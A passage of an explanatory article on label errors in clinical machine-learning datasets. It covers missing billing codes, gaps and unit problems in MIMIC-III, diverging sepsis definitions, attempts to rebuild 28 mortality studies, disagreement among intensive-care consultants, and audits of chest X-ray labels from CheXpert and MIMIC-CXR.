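| Perfect model predicts diabetes | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Perfect model predicts no diabetes | 0 | 800 | 800 |

Only 7% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model's measured accuracy is 93%. Measured precision falls much further because all the wrong labels belong to the 200 patients with diabetes. In general, if a share u of true cases lacks the code and no patient has the code by mistake, a perfect model has a measured precision of 1 − u.

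A perfect model would have a precision of 65% only if 35% of true cases lack the code. If Searle and colleagues' maximum of 35% instead means 35 missing codes for every 100 recorded, the model's precision would be 100 / 135, or 74%. On the same reading, its precision for hypertension, with 16 missing codes per 100 recorded, would be 86%.

A model that learned to miss the same 70 patients as the coders would score 100% on both measures, despite missing more than a third of the people with diabetes. Real models do learn some of a hospital's coding habits. Li, Schlegel and colleagues tested PLM-ICD, a model trained on MIMIC-III's codes, against two sets of codes for the same hospital stays. Of the eight codes it ranked highest for each stay, 78% matched the hospital's codes, but only 55% matched those of the MDACE coders.

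This makes it hard to tell how good current coding systems are. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on MIMIC-IV. PLM-ICD had the highest F1 on common codes, at 0.66, ahead of systems built on much larger language models. F1 combines precision and recall, and the perfect model in the diabetes example would score 0.79. PLM-ICD may have had an advantage over the larger models for reasons unrelated to recognising disease, because it was trained on the hospital's own coding.

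## Missing and inconsistent fields in MIMIC-III

Researchers mostly use MIMIC-III's vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions as model inputs, but they also calculate labels from them. For example, a program might label a patient "sepsis" if blood tests show failing organs and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. If a blood test is missing and the program treats the result as normal, it can label a patient with sepsis "no sepsis".

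Derived labels such as sepsis depend heavily on the rule that produces them. When researchers applied six definitions of sepsis to the same intensive-care patients in Boston, the share labeled as having sepsis ranged from 9% to 49%.

### How measurements enter the record

A bedside monitor measures heart rate continuously, but MIMIC-III's charts hold only the readings that a nurse verified, roughly one an hour. Laboratory results come from a different hospital system and exist only if someone ordered the test. Johnson and colleagues, who built the database, report an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. They changed the hospital's raw data as little as possible.

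Some recorded values are wrong. The 2016 review of critical care data by Johnson and colleagues describes a high potassium reading from a blood sample whose red cells had burst. A doctor who reads the staff's comment about the sample ignores the number, but a program that reads only the number uses it as if it were correct. Many monitors also repeat the last good reading when the signal is poor, which can hide a real change in the patient.

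The gaps aren't random either, because staff order tests when they are worried. The review suggests that doctors skip many measurements because they expect a normal result. Patients with complete records therefore tend to be sicker, and a researcher who drops every patient with a gap will probably be left with an unusually ill group. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) rebuilt the patient groups from published studies of mortality. Of the patients with complete data for a severity score, 17.9% died in hospital, compared with 12.7% of a group selected only by age, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

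That group can also be much smaller. *Prognostic accuracy of the serum lactate level, the SOFA score* started with 3,713 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. After the researchers excluded minors and patients without a full set of first-day laboratory results, 1,865 remained.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by what makes a gap more likely:

| Kind | The chance of a gap depends on | Example |
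| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A laboratory machine breaks down |
| Missing at random | Only values that are in the record | Doctors order a second test mainly for patients whose first blood test was abnormal |
| Missing not at random | Something that is not in the record, such as the missing value itself | A doctor judges by eye that a patient's liver is fine and orders no test |

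The name "missing at random" is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern, but the recorded values fully explain it. Among patients with the same first result, chance determines who gets the second test.

The third kind causes the most trouble. Suppose that doctors measure bilirubin, a sign of liver function, only in the 30 of 100 patients who look ill, and find an average of 3.0 mg/dl. The other 70 would have averaged 0.7, which is normal. The true average for all 100 is 1.39, but a program that fills each gap with the average of the recorded values gives all 70 a bilirubin of 3.0. Filling the gaps with a normal value works much better here, although it hides any liver disease that the doctors didn't suspect.

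Liu and colleagues think all three kinds probably occur together in most hospital datasets, and point out that they are often hard to tell apart. The 2016 review recommends treating them as assumptions of an analysis rather than properties of the data. Many researchers have stated no assumption. The review cites a survey of 44 clinical studies, 16 of which never mentioned missing data.

A model can also learn from which values are missing. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (Khaled, Sabir and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark on MIMIC-IV in which GRU-D, a neural network that tracks missing values, scored 0.88 on AUROC, compared with 0.81 for simpler models. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome, such as death, than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5.) Part of the gain may come from other differences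 between the models, but transformers, a different type of network, matched GRU-D when their input also showed which values were missing.

### What a missing rate of 96% means

Liu and colleagues found that the variable most often missing in MIMIC-III has no value at all for 96% of patients, whereas every patient has a date of birth.

It is not always clear which patients an average covers. Liu and colleagues also write that MIMIC-III has 753 types of laboratory measurement, each with an average of 8.13 observations per patient. Across all 46,520 patients, that would be about 285 million results. Kurniati, Rojas and colleagues counted only 27.9 million in *The Assessment of Data Quality Issues for Process Mining in Healthcare* (2019). The average presumably leaves out patients who never had the test.

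Other researchers count the hours without a value instead of the patients without one. If every patient has a certain blood test once a day, the missing rate is 0% by patient but 96% by hour, because 23 of every 24 hours have no result. These gaps are not errors, since nobody would draw a patient's blood every hour just to fill them.

*MedLens* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calculated missing rates for the 77 most frequent of MIMIC-III's more than 7,000 kinds of measurement. These 77 make up 58% of the numerical records, yet many were absent for some patients, and staff rarely recorded them every hour. To get a complete hourly series, the researchers estimated missing values from nearby ones, then copied earlier or later values into the remaining gaps, and entered zero where there was nothing to copy. A zero is harmless for some variables but impossible for others, such as a living patient's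 blood pressure.

MIMIC-IV has similar gaps. Khaled and colleagues report that some laboratory tests and treatments appear in fewer than 5% of patient encounters.

### Missing and conflicting times

Kurniati and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the order of events in each patient's treatment, so they needed to know when each event happened and which patient and admission it belonged to. The patient number was never missing, but other fields often were:

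| Field | Missing | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of a billed procedure | 82.3% | |
| Times of admission, discharge, emergency care and death | 37.1% | Many patients survived or did not come through the emergency department |
| Admission number of a laboratory result | 20.6% | Some tests took place in outpatient clinics |
| Time of a clinical note | 15.0% | The date is usually available |
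| Time of a microbiology sample | 7.5% | The date is usually available |
| Admission number of a charted observation | 0.1% | |

The 37.1% is an example of why it is risky to count every empty cell as missing data. A patient who left hospital alive has no time of death to record, so that empty field is not missing data under Liu and colleagues' definition.

Some recorded times are misleading. Every prescription has the time 00:00 because the table stores only dates, so a drug prescribed on the afternoon of admission appears to come before the patient arrived. Two tables both hold admission dates for 24,549 admissions, but the dates matched in only 1,696 cases. Kurniati and colleagues recommend using the main admissions table and ignoring the other. They also found patients whose discharge came after their death, but this turned out to be the hospital's normal administrative procedure.

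To protect patients' privacy, MIMIC-III's makers shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, using one random offset per patient. Intervals, times of day and days of the week are still correct, but two people treated on the same day in Boston may appear 85 years apart. Researchers therefore can't use the dates to study, for example, how a crowded ward affects care.

The makers also changed the birth dates of patients over 89, so these patients appear to be more than 300 years old. If 5% of a group were 91 but recorded as 300, the group's average age would be about ten years too high.

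### Two record systems and mixed units

In 2008 the hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The two systems use different item numbers for the same measurement. Heart rate, for example, is item 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision. A researcher who searches only for item 211 will find no heart rates for the later patients and may conclude that the values are missing.

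Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*, had to combine six item numbers for systolic blood pressure and 26 for urine output. Temperature had four item numbers, two in Fahrenheit and two in Celsius. Fluid intake was recorded so differently in the two source systems that MIMIC-III's makers left it in separate tables.

Kurniati and colleagues used those tables to identify which record system staff had used for each admission. The shifted dates hide the calendar year, so the record system is one of the few ways to separate earlier patients from later ones. All 19,623 admissions in the MetaVision period ended with a discharge, as they should, but 45 of the 35,833 in the CareVue period did not.

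Purushotham and colleagues also found mixed units within a single variable. Some prescriptions, for instance, were in milligrams and others in "doses". They published the rule they used to clean them:

1. If all records of a variable have the same unit, leave them alone.
2. If one unit accounts for at least 90% of the records, keep those and drop the rest.
3. Otherwise, convert all the records to one unit.
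4. If there is no reliable conversion, drop the variable.

Suppose a drug has 1,000 records, of which 920 are in milligrams and 80 in grams. The rule deletes the 80, although they could be converted to milligrams by multiplying by 1,000. If the split were 850 and 150, the rule would convert the 150 and lose nothing. Deletion is quick and usually loses little data, but it turns an inconsistency into missing data. If all 80 records came from one ward, the new gaps would also be non-random.

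The same researchers found numbers stored as text, several values with the same timestamp, and ranges in place of single values. They replaced each range with its midpoint, and averaged or added values that shared a timestamp, depending on the variable. Adding makes sense for urine collected through two tubes, but not for two readings of the same temperature.

Data cleaning can matter as much as the choice of model. The 2016 review describes an experiment on predicting death that compared logistic regression, a simple method, with the random forest, a more flexible one. On uncleaned data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.832 and the random forest 0.841. After the researchers removed implausible values, logistic regression did better, with 0.848 to the random forest's 0.843.

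### How a gap becomes a wrong label

The simplest example is death after discharge. Liu and colleagues note that researchers sometimes assume patients without follow-up data are alive. MIMIC-III takes deaths outside the hospital from a US Social Security file, so a patient whose death is missing from that file gets the label "survived".

Sepsis labels require more steps. The usual definition, Sepsis-3, applies when an infection has led to organ dysfunction. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* turns this into a rule for MIMIC-III. A patient has a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture and then prescribed antibiotics less than 72 hours later, or prescribed antibiotics and then ordered a culture within 24 hours. The patient has sepsis if their SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score also rose by at least 2 points between 48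 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing).

A hypothetical patient has a suspected infection and a previous score of 0, but nobody took the arterial blood sample needed to score the lungs.

| Organ system | Measurement | True points | Points if missing counts as normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs | None (oxygen ratio would have been 280) | 2 | 0 |
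| Blood clotting | Platelets 130 | 1 | 1 |
| Liver | None (bilirubin would have been 1.0) | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure normal | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | Fully conscious | 0 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 1 |

The patient has sepsis, but the derived label is "no sepsis". The missing liver test did no harm, because the true value was normal.

*MGP-AttTCN*, a study of sepsis prediction on MIMIC-III, counts missing parts of the score as normal. An earlier study it builds on calculated no total if any part was missing. Public code for MIMIC-IV also enters zero for missing parts, according to tool documentation on SkillsMP, which warns users not to present such scores as complete.

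A missing earlier score can instead produce a false sepsis label. Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease always scores 2 points for the kidneys. If the program has no earlier results and assumes a previous score of 0, it calculates a rise of 2 points and labels any suspected infection as sepsis, even though the patient's kidney function has not changed.

Recorded times can also cause errors. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics at 8 p.m. on Monday and orders a culture at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, the gap is 10 hours and the patient meets the rule for suspected infection. But MIMIC-III records the prescription as Monday at 00:00. A program that uses that time calculates a gap of 30 hours, so the patient doesn't meet the rule and is labeled "no sepsis".

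*The Impact of Common Variations in Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score Calculation* (2024) measured how much the method of filling in missing values affects sepsis labels in 1,064,459 stays at five Massachusetts hospitals. The oxygen ratio from arterial blood was missing on at least one day for 98.6% of patients, bilirubin for 68.5% and the coma score for 57.2%. These figures cover all hospital patients, and the gaps in intensive care are probably smaller. The researchers compared three methods: entering a normal value, carrying the last value forward, and averaging the worst values from the days before and after. The three methods produced almost identical sepsis labels, with a kappa of 0.99.

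Two other choices had large effects:

| Patients | Choice | Share with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | Lungs scored from arterial blood only | 13.3% |
| All | Fingertip oxygen readings used as a substitute | 18.3% |
| Sepsis that began before admission | Previous score assumed normal | 11.6% |
| Sepsis that began before admission | Previous score estimated from known diseases and old tests | 6.9% |

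Using a fingertip reading when there was no arterial sample changed the label for roughly 54,000 stays. This substitution is also a way of handling missing data, so the study's conclusion that such handling makes little difference depends on not counting it.

It isn't clear that the new labels are better. Mortality among patients labeled as having sepsis was 10.3% without the fingertip readings and 8.1% with them. If the substitution only added patients, about 2% of those added died, which suggests that many of them were only mildly ill. Assuming normal lungs may have been reasonable for most of them, since doctors tend to skip arterial samples in patients who are breathing well.

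SOFA-2, an updated score, has explicit rules for missing data. According to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis assessment framework*, researchers may substitute fingertip readings for missing arterial samples and assume that a missing coma score is normal. These rules should make labels more consistent between studies, though not necessarily more accurate.

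*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, a 2026 comparison on MIMIC-IV and two other databases, still assumed a previous score of 0 for patients without documented organ disease. The researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the rise in score for patients with chronic conditions.

### One patient group, six definitions

Studies that use the name Sepsis-3 on MIMIC-III label different patients as septic. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm* counts a patient as infected if a culture was taken and antibiotics were given. *Using machine learning methods to predict in-hospital mortality of sepsis patients* identifies infections from billing codes and requires a SOFA score higher than 2. *Development of a nomogram to predict 30-day mortality of patients* with sepsis-related brain dysfunction accepts a score of 2 but requires a positive culture. A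 patient who received antibiotics and had a negative culture, no infection code and a SOFA score that rose from 0 to 2 has sepsis only under the first definition.

The widest comparison covers 11,791 adults whose first intensive-care admission in Boston fell between 2008 and 2012. It sets Sepsis-3 against five older definitions, including two sets of billing codes named after the researchers Angus and Martin:

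| Definition | Share of patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | 49.1% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 31.9% |
| Angus | 28.6% |
| Martin | 14.7% |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | 11.0% |
| Codes that name sepsis explicitly | 9.0% |

The labels of at least 40% of these patients differ between the first definition and the last. So many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition partly because organ dysfunction is common in intensive care. Three quarters of the patients had a SOFA score of at least 2, the Sepsis-3 threshold for organ dysfunction, so most of those with a suspected infection met the definition.

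The narrower definitions select sicker patients. Of the patients with an explicit sepsis code, 30.1% died in hospital, compared with 14.5% of those who met Sepsis-3. The comparison had no certain diagnosis to check against, so none of these percentages is an error rate. A model trained on one definition and tested on another would appear to make many mistakes even if it had learned the first definition perfectly.

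### Rebuilding 28 studies of mortality

Death in hospital is a much clearer label than sepsis, but studies that predict it are also hard to compare. For *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson and colleagues tried to rebuild the patient groups in 28 published studies, which reported 38 experiments on MIMIC data. They followed the published descriptions and did not contact the original researchers.

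They first removed records unsuitable for any mortality study. Some stays had no heart rate or no charted observations, often because of clerical errors. Others were administrative "readmissions" of organ donors who had already died. They also removed stays shorter than four hours.

In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. These are some of the results:

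| Patients in the published study | Reported number | Rebuilt number | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | +115% |
| Patients with a code for acute kidney failure | 1,400 | 4,741 | +239% |
| Adults in the medical unit for 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 | 18,396 | +90% |
| Patients with codes for alcohol withdrawal | 3,054 | 1,985 | −35% |
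| Everyone over 15 | 24,508 | 28,795 | +17% |
| A group described in full in a doctoral thesis | 10,066 | 10,696 | +6% |

The first row shows the largest absolute difference, 11,767 patients. The last row suggests that much of the problem is missing detail, since a thesis has more room for a full description than a conference paper. Many papers didn't specify the minimum length of stay or whether they counted a patient's second admission. Even "patients in the medical unit" is ambiguous, because doctors from one unit sometimes treat patients who are in another.

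Some of the differences may come from the version of the database. Many of the studies used MIMIC-II, the previous version, which took the start and end times of each stay from a different hospital system than MIMIC-III does. The times usually differ by no more than a few hours, but that is enough to change whether a patient meets a criterion such as "at least 24 hours".

The share of patients who died also varied. One study reported that 12.1% of its patients died within a year of leaving hospital, but the figure for the rebuilt group was 24.6%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this study and two similar ones left out deaths in hospital without saying so. That would explain the gap in this study, because 12.5% of the rebuilt group died in hospital, and subtracting 12.5 from 24.6 leaves 12.1.

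Johnson and colleagues then trained two standard models on each rebuilt group, without tuning them. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. This could mean that the newer methods in those papers added little, and that carefully selecting and cleaning the data matters more. But the rebuilt groups often contained different patients from the originals, so outcomes in some of them may have been easier to predict.

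Only 3 of the 28 papers came with public code, which Johnson and colleagues consider the simplest way to make a patient group reproducible. Progress since then seems slow. Khaled and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few studies use the same data preparation, training and test sets, and performance measures.

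## Disagreement among the clinicians who supply labels

Researchers who distrust billing codes and sepsis rules can ask doctors to label patients directly, but doctors often label the same patient differently. When eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 cases, their agreement beyond chance was little more than a third of the maximum possible. Predictions from models trained on each consultant's ratings agreed even less.

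Chest X-rays are a harder case because their labels usually come from software that searches the radiologist's written report. A second radiologist who looks at the image often rejects the label. The software may have misread the report, the first radiologist may have left something out of it, or the two radiologists may interpret the image differently.

### Eleven consultants and 60 cases

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had eleven consultants independently rate 60 cases drawn at random from 80,291 hourly patient records. Each case consisted of six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support blood pressure), the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, the oxygen level in the blood, the mean arterial pressure and the heart rate. The ratings ran from A (relatively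 stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Agreement among the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

The researchers then trained a separate random forest on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. They had considered MIMIC-III for this test, but its patients were too different. Only 5.9% of its admissions involved adrenaline or noradrenaline, compared with 31.5% in Bern and 40% of the Glasgow cases.

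| Bern records | Fleiss' kappa | Average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 2,600 | 0.236 | 0.255 |
| Patients who left alive | 0.174 | 0.21 |
| Patients who died | 0.267 | 0.28 |

Agreement between individual pairs ranged from none (−0.01) to 0.48. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that clinicians seem to agree more about which patients will die than about which are ready to leave. The gap is small here, but it was wider in one version of a later test that used five hours of readings per patient, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.579 for dying and 0.294 for being ready to leave. But the consultants gave few E ratings, so the models had few examples of dying patients to learn from.

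Some of the disagreement comes from how the consultants used the scale. Consultant 2 gave two of the 60 cases a C and six an E, while Consultant 8 gave 22 a C and only one an E. Both rated consistently enough for a model to predict their ratings fairly well, but the kappa between the two models was only 0.27 on the Bern records. The consultants also seem to have weighed the evidence differently. The noradrenaline dose mattered most when Consultant 4 gave an A, and the oxygen concentration mattered most when Consultant 2 did.

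Other specialists disagree about as much. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite kappas of 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing breast lesions and 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression. Strict written rules may help. The five annotators who reached a kappa of 0.87 on pulse recordings marked a recording as bad if it failed any of three conditions. Ding and colleagues also let them answer "not sure" and discarded those recordings. Such rules are much harder to write for how ill a patient is.

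### Majority vote or the most consistent consultants

Dataset makers often settle disagreements by majority vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues tested whether it would be better to exclude some annotators first. They measured how "learnable" each consultant's ratings were by using cross-validation to find the share a model could predict correctly without having been trained on them. This share ranged from 50% to 77%. Only consultants who scored above 70%, apparently Consultants 2, 4 and 8, had a vote in the second consensus.

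They then trained one model on each consensus and tested both on the Bern records. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave an A to a patient who left alive or an E to one who died. The model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants was correct 25.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the model trained on the learnable consultants' majority vote. The second model also beat almost all the models trained on a single consultant.

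The scoring rule may explain much of this difference, because B, C and D always counted as wrong. Suppose four consultants rate a patient A, five rate the patient B and two C. The most common rating is B, so a model that learns it gets no credit, even if the patient leaves intensive care within the hour. Consultants 2 and 4 produced the models that recognised the most discharges, so a consensus in which they hold two of the three votes has an advantage that may have little to do with consistency.

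The later test supports this suspicion. For each of 1,064 patients, the researchers converted five hourly ratings to numbers, from 1 for A to 5 for E, and averaged them, giving more weight to the later hours. Under strict scoring, only an average of exactly 1 counted as predicting that the patient would leave alive, and an average had to be above 4 to count as predicting death. Under looser scoring, an average of 3 or less predicted leaving alive and 4 or more predicted death. The learnable consensus did significantly better than the full majority vote under strict scoring, but only slightly better under looser scoring.

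The correlation between a consultant's learnability and their model's accuracy changed sign, from 0.64 under strict scoring to −0.51 under looser scoring. With only eleven consultants, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it gives little reason to think that learnable consultants are better judges. They need not be, because a consultant who looked only at the noradrenaline dose would be perfectly learnable but would misjudge every patient whose main problem was something else.

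Sylolypavan and colleagues also take these correlations as evidence that there may be no "super expert" whose opinion should settle disputes. This test is weak because the consultants were anonymous, so the researchers didn't know who was senior and used learnability as a substitute for expertise.

The training set also has only 60 cases, so the margin of error on a learnability score of 70% is about 12 percentage points, and chance probably affected which consultants got a vote. Models trained on so few cases can also give very different predictions for new patients when only a handful of their training ratings differ. No consultant rated the same case twice, so the study can't distinguish occasional slips from settled differences of opinion.

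Finally, the Bern database has no severity ratings, so the researchers used outcomes instead. They acknowledge that patients rated A don't always leave within the hour, and that many patients who are an E on arrival survive the next hour. A model could therefore rate severity perfectly and still score badly. The low agreement between the models doesn't depend on outcomes, so it is the firmer result. A much larger trial with actual severity ratings is needed to support the claim that a consensus can be learned.

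### From a radiology report to a label

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray usually has a "Findings" section, which describes the image, and an "Impression" section, which summarises what it means. Three large public datasets get their labels by running software on such reports:

| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Labelling software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | NegBio |
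| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | CheXpert labeller |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston (as for MIMIC-III) | 377,110 | CheXpert labeller and NegBio |

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, describe how their labeller works. It covers 14 categories, including "support devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "no finding", and has three steps:

1. Search the Impression for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled, such as different ways of mentioning fluid around the lungs.
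2. Classify each mention with rules about the grammar of the sentence. The program looks first for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again. A mention that matches none of the rules counts as positive.
3. Combine the mentions. One positive mention makes the label "present". Otherwise one uncertain mention makes it "uncertain", and failing that, one negative mention makes it "absent". If there is no mention at all, the label is blank.

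The order of the rules in step 2 matters. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" means that there may be air around the lung, but a program that checked for negation first would match "exclude" and record "absent". Some phrases are vague, such as "heart size is stable", which is labeled "uncertain" because the heart may already have been enlarged.

NegBio also looks for negation and uncertainty, but it originally used general-purpose medical software to detect mentions of medical conditions, and Irvin and colleagues found that software unreliable on their reports. The final labels in ChestX-ray14 are yes or no. The reports behind those labels are not public, so outsiders can't run better software on them.

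Two radiologists annotated 1,000 Stanford reports to test the labelling programs, and settled their differences by discussion. The CheXpert labeller had an average F1 of 0.948 for finding mentions, 0.899 for recognising negation and 0.770 for recognising uncertainty. On uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, it scored 0.762, against 0.167 for the older software. The comparison favours the CheXpert labeller because its designers wrote its rules for reports from the same hospital.

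These scores measure how well software reads reports, not whether the labels match the images. The biggest risk comes from blank labels, because researchers commonly treat any finding the radiologist didn't mention as absent, just as they do a condition with no billing code.

### Checking labels against the images

*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) reprints an audit of ChestX-ray14 first published in 2019. A radiologist looked at about 700 images from that dataset and from MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. For most ChestX-ray14 categories, the share of positive labels that were correct was 10–30% lower than the dataset's documentation reported. According to the AuntMinnie news article *Study*, the labels were poor even after allowing for reporting style and differences between readers. MURA's labels were more accurate,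 except for patients with worn joints, where only 60% of the abnormal images were labelled abnormal.

With only one reader, it is hard to say how many rejected labels other radiologists would have accepted. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) had more readers and compared only labels made by radiologists, using 500 X-ray studies from CheXpert's test set. Five radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote became the image label. Another radiologist had labelled the reports' Impression sections without seeing the images.

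| Category | Positive images, out of 500 | Kappa between report and image labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support devices | 261 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 104 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally dense area) | 264 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 78 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 151 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| No finding | 62 | 0.29 |
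| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 153 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened centre of the chest) | 253 | −0.05 to 0.10 |

Averaged over the eight categories, kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43. The lower figure comes from counting every uncertain report label as a disagreement, and the higher one from counting it as an agreement. Even a perfect labelling program would therefore often disagree with people who read the images.

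A radiologist reviewed the disagreements and found several causes. Of the 151 images with an enlarged heart, 101 had reports that didn't yield that label from the Impression. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Sometimes they mention it only in the Findings. The opposite happened with pleural effusion, where 65 images had a positive report label but a negative image label. Many of those reports used phrases such as "trace residual" effusion, because the radiologist knew from earlier X-rays that there had been more fluid. Someone who saw only the latest image didn't consider the remaining trace enough to count.

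The labelling instructions may also have caused disagreements. The report reader had to choose the most specific category and leave broader ones blank, so a report of an enlarged heart got no label for "enlarged cardiomediastinum". Jain and colleagues suggest that this rule explains the 223 disagreements in that category, but it can explain at most about a quarter of them, because their scores for cardiomegaly imply that only about 60 reports were labelled positive for cardiomegaly. Most of the other disagreements probably involve reports that didn't mention an enlarged cardiomediastinum.

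Reports can contain clues to findings they don't mention. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict from the report what an image classifier had detected in the X-ray. The language model's labels agreed with the five image readers' labels better than the report reader's did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1.

### Two recent audits of MIMIC-CXR

Audits from 2025 and 2026 attribute errors to different parts of the labeling process. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

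| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | 85% and 80% | 85% and 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% and 95% | 50% and 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% and 70% | 70% and 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% and 40% | 35% and 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% and 30% | 30% and 40% |

Overall, they agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and about half of the CheXpert labels. Rare labels made up as much of the sample as common ones, so these figures are not error rates for the full datasets. The CheXpert labeller has no category for lung cancer, only "lung lesion". If Rafferty and Rajan renamed that category, many of the "lung cancer" labels may have been correct as "lung lesion". Without the lung cancer labels, agreement on MIMIC-CXR rises to 59% and 65%.

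When a radiologist rejected a label, Rafferty and Rajan checked the report. In MIMIC-CXR, it supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in 8, and neither in 5. (These add up to 74, but the paper gives a total of 71.) For CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases. In one example, the label was "pneumonia" although the report described nothing that suggested it. Rafferty and Rajan therefore attribute the errors mainly to the labeling software.

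That is surprising given how well the labeller did on the 1,000 test reports. The handling of uncertain labels may explain this. In CheXpert's training data, uncertain pneumonia labels outnumber positive ones by more than three to one, so a sample that counted both as "pneumonia" would consist mostly of uncertain cases. The radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make it out.

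Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, instead blame what radiologists leave out of their reports. Their own radiologists examined 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies and found an enlarged heart in half of them. The dataset's labels recorded it in only 14 of those 1,080 cases, for a kappa of 0.011. In 55 of the 1,066 missed cases, the radiologist who wrote the report had explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart. The other 1,011 reports didn't mention enlargement, and 979 of these cases were labeled "no finding".

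The labels missed 99% of the enlarged hearts in this sample, but the sample was unusual. It excluded patients who went to intensive care and all X-rays from portable machines. The dataset's label was "no finding" for 92.5% of the studies, compared with 9% in CheXpert. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues stress that nearly half of the "no finding" studies showed an enlarged heart, but they had chosen a sample in which half of all the studies did. The Stanford comparison, in which two thirds of enlarged hearts had no positive or uncertain report label, is probably a better guide to the size of the problem.

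The two audits are compatible because they looked for opposite errors. Rafferty and Rajan mostly started from labels naming a disease, so they could find false positives but few missing labels. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues started from images with an enlarged heart and found the missing labels. Both audits found that most of the positive cardiomegaly labels they checked were right. In the first, radiologists accepted 80% and 95% of MIMIC-CXR's cardiomegaly labels, and in the second, 14 of the 16 positive labels were right. A positive cardiomegaly label in MIMIC-CXR is therefore usually reliable, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the heart is not enlarged.

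### Readers with different information

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) question whether the image readers' labels should be treated as final. They had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without the reports, and separately label the reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images.

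Across 12 abnormalities, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative for the images, so each source included positives that the other lacked.

The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces (kappa 0.94), but the report labels and image labels had a kappa of only about 0.22. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever can call a white patch "consolidation", while someone who sees only the image may choose the broader term "lung opacity". For atelectasis, the two image readers barely agreed (kappa 0.15).

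Labels can differ even within one report. Fytas and colleagues labelled the Findings and Impression sections of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately, and the average kappa between the two sections was 0.31. Some of this disagreement reflects a real difference between describing an image and interpreting it, but some may be error, since expert labels for reports aren't always right. *CLEAR* (2025) used GPT-4o to find suspicious labels in MIMIC-CXR's expert-labelled reports, and a radiologist then annotated those reports again from scratch.

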